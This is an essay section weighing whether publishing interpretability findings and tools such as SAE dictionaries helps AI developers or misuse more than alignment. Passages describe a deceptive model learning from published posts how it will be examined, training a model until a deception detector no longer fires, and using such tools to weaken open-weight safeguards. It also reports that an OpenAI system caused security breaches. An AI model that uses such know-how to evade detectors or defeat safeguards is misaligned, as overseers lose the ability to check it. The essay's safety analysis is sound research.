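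They concluded that the decision depends on how much a finding helps alignment compared with how much it helps developers. One can write this as a sum. Suppose alignment researchers need *A* more years to learn how to control a dangerous system, developers need *D* years to build one, and *A* is larger than *D*. A finding that saves the two groups *a* and *d* years changes the shortfall to

$$(A-a)-(D-d)=(A-D)-(a-d)$$

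which is an improvement only if *a* is larger than *d*. With invented values of six and five years, a finding that saves both groups 10% saves them 0.6 and 0.5 years, so the shortfall falls from 1 year to 0.9. An equal percentage gain would therefore be acceptable. The danger is that developers might gain far more.

Hobbhahn and Chan gave several reasons to fear this. Most people in machine learning care more about performance than alignment, so most readers of a widely published finding would too. They also expected the tools most useful for safety to be the most useful to developers. And they thought a few findings would have most of the impact, so five harmless publications are weak evidence that a major one would be safe.

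They recommended showing the riskiest work to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. They considered new insights into how networks work the riskiest, detection methods such as probes less risky, and another example of a known kind of circuit only slightly risky. In a footnote, they guessed that a sparse-coding solution to superposition would help developers less than a deeper insight into transformers. SAEs are a form of sparse coding, so by this reasoning free SAE dictionaries are among the safer things to publish.

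Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, supported interpretability research but thought that not all of it should stay public. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Soares guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve AI systems, and that secrecy would hinder its growth. But Soares expected a successful field to start "stumbling across serious capabilities improvements before it saves us", and to need privacy by then. Soares proposed a network of researchers at different organisations who would share findings freely with each other and promise not to use them to build more powerful AI. Soares added that keeping outright capabilities research private was much more important.

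Hobbhahn had made a more optimistic case the year before in *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* (2022), using a comparison with biosecurity. Scientists who make a virus more dangerous to develop a vaccine certainly create a threat, but they may not produce a defence. Developing a vaccine against a whole family of viruses doesn't require a new threat. Hobbhahn thought many interpretability tools were more like the second case. If a tool reveals that a model is dangerous, people can switch the model off at once, whereas a developer who learns something from the same tool still has to turn it into an improvement. Researchers can also use such tools on existing models, and during training, before deployment.

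Hobbhahn's best argument is that developers can improve models by trial and error without understanding them, while detecting a deceptive model probably requires looking inside it. How much this matters depends on whether the tools can detect deception. A commenter also warned that future models will probably read anything researchers post online, so a deceptive model could learn how people plan to examine it.

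### Arguments against secrecy

The most persuasive reply to Soares came from a commenter who thought people underestimated the harm of secrecy because they saw interpretability as a theory problem. If one big insight would solve it, a small group could keep that insight private without losing much. But if progress comes from useful software, secrecy does more harm, since "technology becomes good because it is used". Early cars and open-source machine-learning libraries improved this way, through thousands of small changes. The commenter would accept powerful AI arriving six months sooner if everyone could then look inside their models.

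Later developments support this view of the tools. Volunteers have improved SAELens, and the R-lens corrected a fault in Anthropic's Jacobian lens within about three months. These examples are weaker evidence about whether a deep theoretical insight would also need a large public community.

Other researchers gave their opinions in Hobbhahn and Chan's post. Stephen Casper of MIT pointed out that making a network easier to interpret usually makes it perform worse. Neel Nanda thought choosing what to study mattered more than choosing what to publish, because most research that would be harmful to publish isn't worth doing. Nanda also thought newcomers worried about this far too much. One contributor was much more concerned, believing that proper alignment requires understanding language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, and that anyone who could do that would probably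 also see how to build much better ones.

These disagreements rest on whether AI developers or alignment researchers gain more from the same finding. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post about one of the two papers, argued that developers will gain more because improving AI is easier than aligning it and more people are working on it. Another replied that this doesn't follow. Suppose a developer has 20 promising ideas and enough computing power to test five. A 21st idea changes little unless it is one of the best. If alignment researchers have no workable idea, their first one could help them a great deal.

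The second commenter's logic is right, but interpretability has to supply that workable idea. So far it has supplied useful checks, such as the NLA readings of unspoken suspicions in Claude Opus 4.6, but not a method for making a model safe.

### Induction heads and the H3 design

The usual example of spillover begins with Anthropic's research on induction heads, parts of a model's attention that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace". An attention head in an early layer marks "Lovelace" as following "Ada". When "Ada" appears again, an induction head in a later layer finds the marked token and copies it, so the model predicts "Lovelace".

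Attention is good at this because it compares each token with every earlier one, but the cost grows with the square of the text's length, *N*². A state space model instead keeps a running summary of the text. This takes less computing, but early versions were bad at recalling what had followed a particular word. The H3 paper of December 2022 addressed this weakness. Its design can compare a token with the ones just before it and keep the result in memory, at a cost proportional to *N* log *N*. When a text grows from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens, the two costs grow by factors of

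$$\left(\frac{32{,}768}{2{,}048}\right)^2=256 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{32{,}768\times 15}{2{,}048\times 11}\approx 22$$

where 15 and 11 are the base-2 logarithms of the two lengths.

According to the case study, the H3 paper credits Anthropic's work with inspiring its sketch of how an attention model solves the recall task. The paper on Hyena, a follow-up design, also acknowledges research on how transformers work. The researchers confirmed to Hobbhahn and Chan that the induction-heads research was a core motivation.

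People disagree about how much this matters. Chan replied to the case study that earlier papers had also credited interpretability, but that none of the resulting designs had contributed to the best models, as far as Chan knew. Christopher Potts of Stanford University, who wants to show that interpretability is useful, counts the same episode as a success in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Both could be right, since the best state space model can still perform worse than models that use attention.

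Chan's reply is less reassuring now than it was in 2023. Mamba, a later state space model by one of H3's designers, was tested on an induction-head task. In 2025, NVIDIA and Alibaba replaced most of the attention layers in Nemotron-H and Qwen3-Next with Mamba layers or a related design, so H3's family of designs has reached large, widely used models. But state space models and the recall task both existed before the induction-heads paper. Anthropic's research probably helped the designers see what was missing, but nobody can say how much time it saved them.

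Potts also gives an older example. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way to see what an image classifier's features responded to. They used it to find faults in the early layers of a leading classifier and built a better one.

In both examples, developers learned from a published method or finding and didn't need a publicly released dictionary. A dictionary for someone else's model would have been little help in building their own, so keeping Gemma Scope private would not prevent another case like H3.

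### Interpretability in training since 2025

Dictionaries are more likely to speed up routine development. In the clearest example, Alibaba fine-tuned a small model with a penalty on Chinese features so that it slipped into Chinese less often. This makes a better product but doesn't enable the model to solve harder problems. The example would be stronger evidence if Alibaba had shown that ordinary fine-tuning with the same amount of computing did worse.

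An individual's SAE suite for Qwen 3.8 27B is closer to what people feared in 2023, since it is meant to help train a draft model that makes the larger model run faster. But draft models already worked without SAEs, so the SAEs may add little.

A third example involves Olmo, a model that the non-profit research institute Ai2 releases along with its training data. Ai2 and Goodfire studied preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Their method, predictive data debugging, showed how this training would change Olmo's behaviour and which pairs were responsible. It revealed a problem with harmful requests, which the researchers knew to test for. It also revealed that Olmo had become more willing to write stories about "fart fishing", which nobody would have thought to test for.

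This is useful safety work, but a developer could presumably use the same method to find the training examples that make a model worse at mathematics. This dual use fits Hobbhahn and Chan's prediction that the same tools would help both sides. However, Ekdeep Singh Lubana, one of the researchers, says the open training data made the tracing possible, and Ai2 released that data separately from any dictionary.

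The direct kind of improvement still seems to be missing. Running a model on an SAE's reconstructions makes it worse, as Bushnaq's estimates showed.

The public record shows some borrowed ideas and a few small improvements to training. Laboratories keep most details of their training private, so they could be getting more from interpretability than outsiders know. If spillover grows with usefulness, there may also have been little of it because the tools have not yet been very useful for anything, including safety.

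### OpenAI's talks with Goodfire

At least one leading developer thinks interpretability is worth a lot of money. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (2026), OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, whose backers include Anthropic. Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company.

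The talks are evidence of commercial interest, but they don't show that interpretability has made any model more capable. OpenAI may have wanted Goodfire's researchers, its help in explaining the breaches, or its products. In its funding announcement, Goodfire describes a platform for "intentional design of models", which includes training methods and monitors for models in use. The talks are also weak evidence about free dictionaries, because OpenAI could download Goodfire's two SAEs for free and train a whole suite for a tiny fraction of $5 billion.

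### What a tool adds when the weights are public

Understanding a model's internals can help someone weaken an open-weight model's safeguards. But anyone who has downloaded the weights can also retrain the model, so its safeguards were never secure against a determined person. An interpretability tool adds to the risk only if it makes causing harm easier, cheaper or more reliable than it is with the weights alone.

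Releasing dictionaries probably adds little risk. In most tests so far, simple methods changed a model's behaviour at least as well as SAEs did, which makes SAEs less useful for misuse as well as for safety research. Ready-made lenses also add little risk, because fitting new ones takes little compute. Full suites take a lot of compute to reproduce, but the people who need every layer are mainly trying to trace a computation, not just to change a model's behaviour.

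People with less skill can use the tools in a browser, which could matter more than the money saved. Visitors to Neuronpedia, for example, can steer a model without writing code. However, a website's operators can limit requests or remove a function if people abuse it, while nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

The type of release matters a great deal for both risks.

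| Release | Who can use it | Likely help to developers | Likely help to misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A method or finding | Anyone with a model's weights, including rival laboratories | Potentially large, because it may work on their best models | Varies with the method |
| A dictionary for an open-weight model | Anyone who downloads the model | Small, mostly for adjusting that model | Small, because users can already retrain the model |
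| A dictionary for a closed model | The model's maker, or someone who steals the weights | Clues about the model and its training data | Small, unless the weights leak or the maker relies on the features for monitoring |

A closed model's dictionary is a poor candidate for release without the model, because honest outsiders could do little with it, while an attacker could learn from its labels what the maker monitors for.

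Hobbhahn and Chan also described a harm besides spillover and misuse. If everyone knows how researchers detect deception, a company might train its model until the detector no longer finds any. The model could then pass the test and still deceive people in ways the detector misses. Alibaba's penalty on Chinese features is a harmless example of training against a dictionary, since anyone can see whether the answers are in Chinese. A penalty on a "deception" feature would be much riskier because the result would be harder to check. Their suggestion to keep some safety tests in reserve is a good argument for holding back a few probes or test sets, but not whole dictionaries.

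### What the makers say about risk

In giving reasons for their releases, Google, Alibaba and Anthropic mostly described the benefits, and none addressed whether the tools could also help someone do harm. They may well have decided that the risk was small, and for open-weight models they would probably be right. A short explanation with each release would let outsiders check that reasoning.

Under its general publication policy, Anthropic treats no area of research as automatically safe, weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI development, and formally reviews difficult cases. It published the Jacobian lens, a method that any laboratory can apply to its own models, but kept its NLAs for Claude private. Without access to the reviews, outsiders cannot easily tell how much this choice reflects concern about spillover and how much the commercial value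 of Claude's weights.

Licences probably do little to prevent misuse. Google's licence for its dictionaries and Anthropic's for its NLA code allow use for any purpose. Alibaba's restrictions on Qwen-Scope may deter a company that fears a lawsuit, but they are unlikely to stop someone who plans to break the law.

### What restricted release would cost outsiders

Under Hobbhahn and Chan's proposal, sensitive work would start in private documents and might later move to an alignment forum, a preprint server and finally a conference. They acknowledged that the trusted group that sees the work first usually excludes newcomers. People without an established reputation also depend on public work to get noticed by employers.

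If Anthropic had shared the Jacobian lens only with trusted colleagues, the reviewer who received an early draft could still have tested it. Bakouch, who isn't an interpretability expert, probably could not have, and neither could the person who reported the failed replication on GPT-2. A trusted network would also tend to favour people who already know the laboratories. Korznikov and colleagues, who ran one of the toughest tests of SAEs, are mostly in Moscow, and the Llama Scope team is in Shanghai. American companies seem very unlikely to have given either group early access.

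Secrecy could also change who does the research. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (Mckernon and Shovelain, 2023) recommends caution, including sharing some results only with selected people, but warns that commercial researchers may be less careful if safety-minded ones leave the field. Mckernon and Shovelain expected this effect to be small because commercial researchers already outnumbered the others. They also thought that tools that help people understand AI were much safer than tools that help AI understand itself. That distinction has become hard to apply because language models now write most feature labels and an AI agent has redesigned an SAE.

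A short delay would set outside researchers back less than a permanent restriction. A delay makes sense for a finding that suggests how to build a better model, if somebody uses the time to work out how serious the risk is. Delaying dictionaries would be harder to justify. Gemma Scope 2 came out nine months after Gemma 3, so the model was already ageing when outsiders got the tools to study it.

### Evidence that would change the balance

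The case for restricting dictionaries would be much stronger if one clearly helped to train a more capable model. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning two copies of a model with the same data and compute, using dictionary features for only one. A large gain in reasoning or coding would be worrying, unlike fewer slips into Chinese. Someone could also ask the designers of each major new architecture which published interpretability findings they had used, as Hobbhahn and Chan did for the two papers in 2023. Laboratories could answer the same question about their private models without revealing the details.

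To measure the effect on misuse, a government AI security institute could give two teams the same open-weight model and the same amount of time, let only one team use the released tools, and measure in a secure setting how much the tools helped defeat the model's safeguards. If the two teams did about equally well, nearly all the risk would come from the weights. The institute should also check whether anything the teams learned worked on closed models. That would be more serious, because attackers can't retrain a closed model, so the tools might give them something they couldn't get any other way.

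The answer could also change if developers learned to make open-weight models that stayed safe even after retraining. A dictionary that revealed how the protection worked might then become the easiest way to bypass it, so its makers would have a good reason to run this comparison before releasing it.
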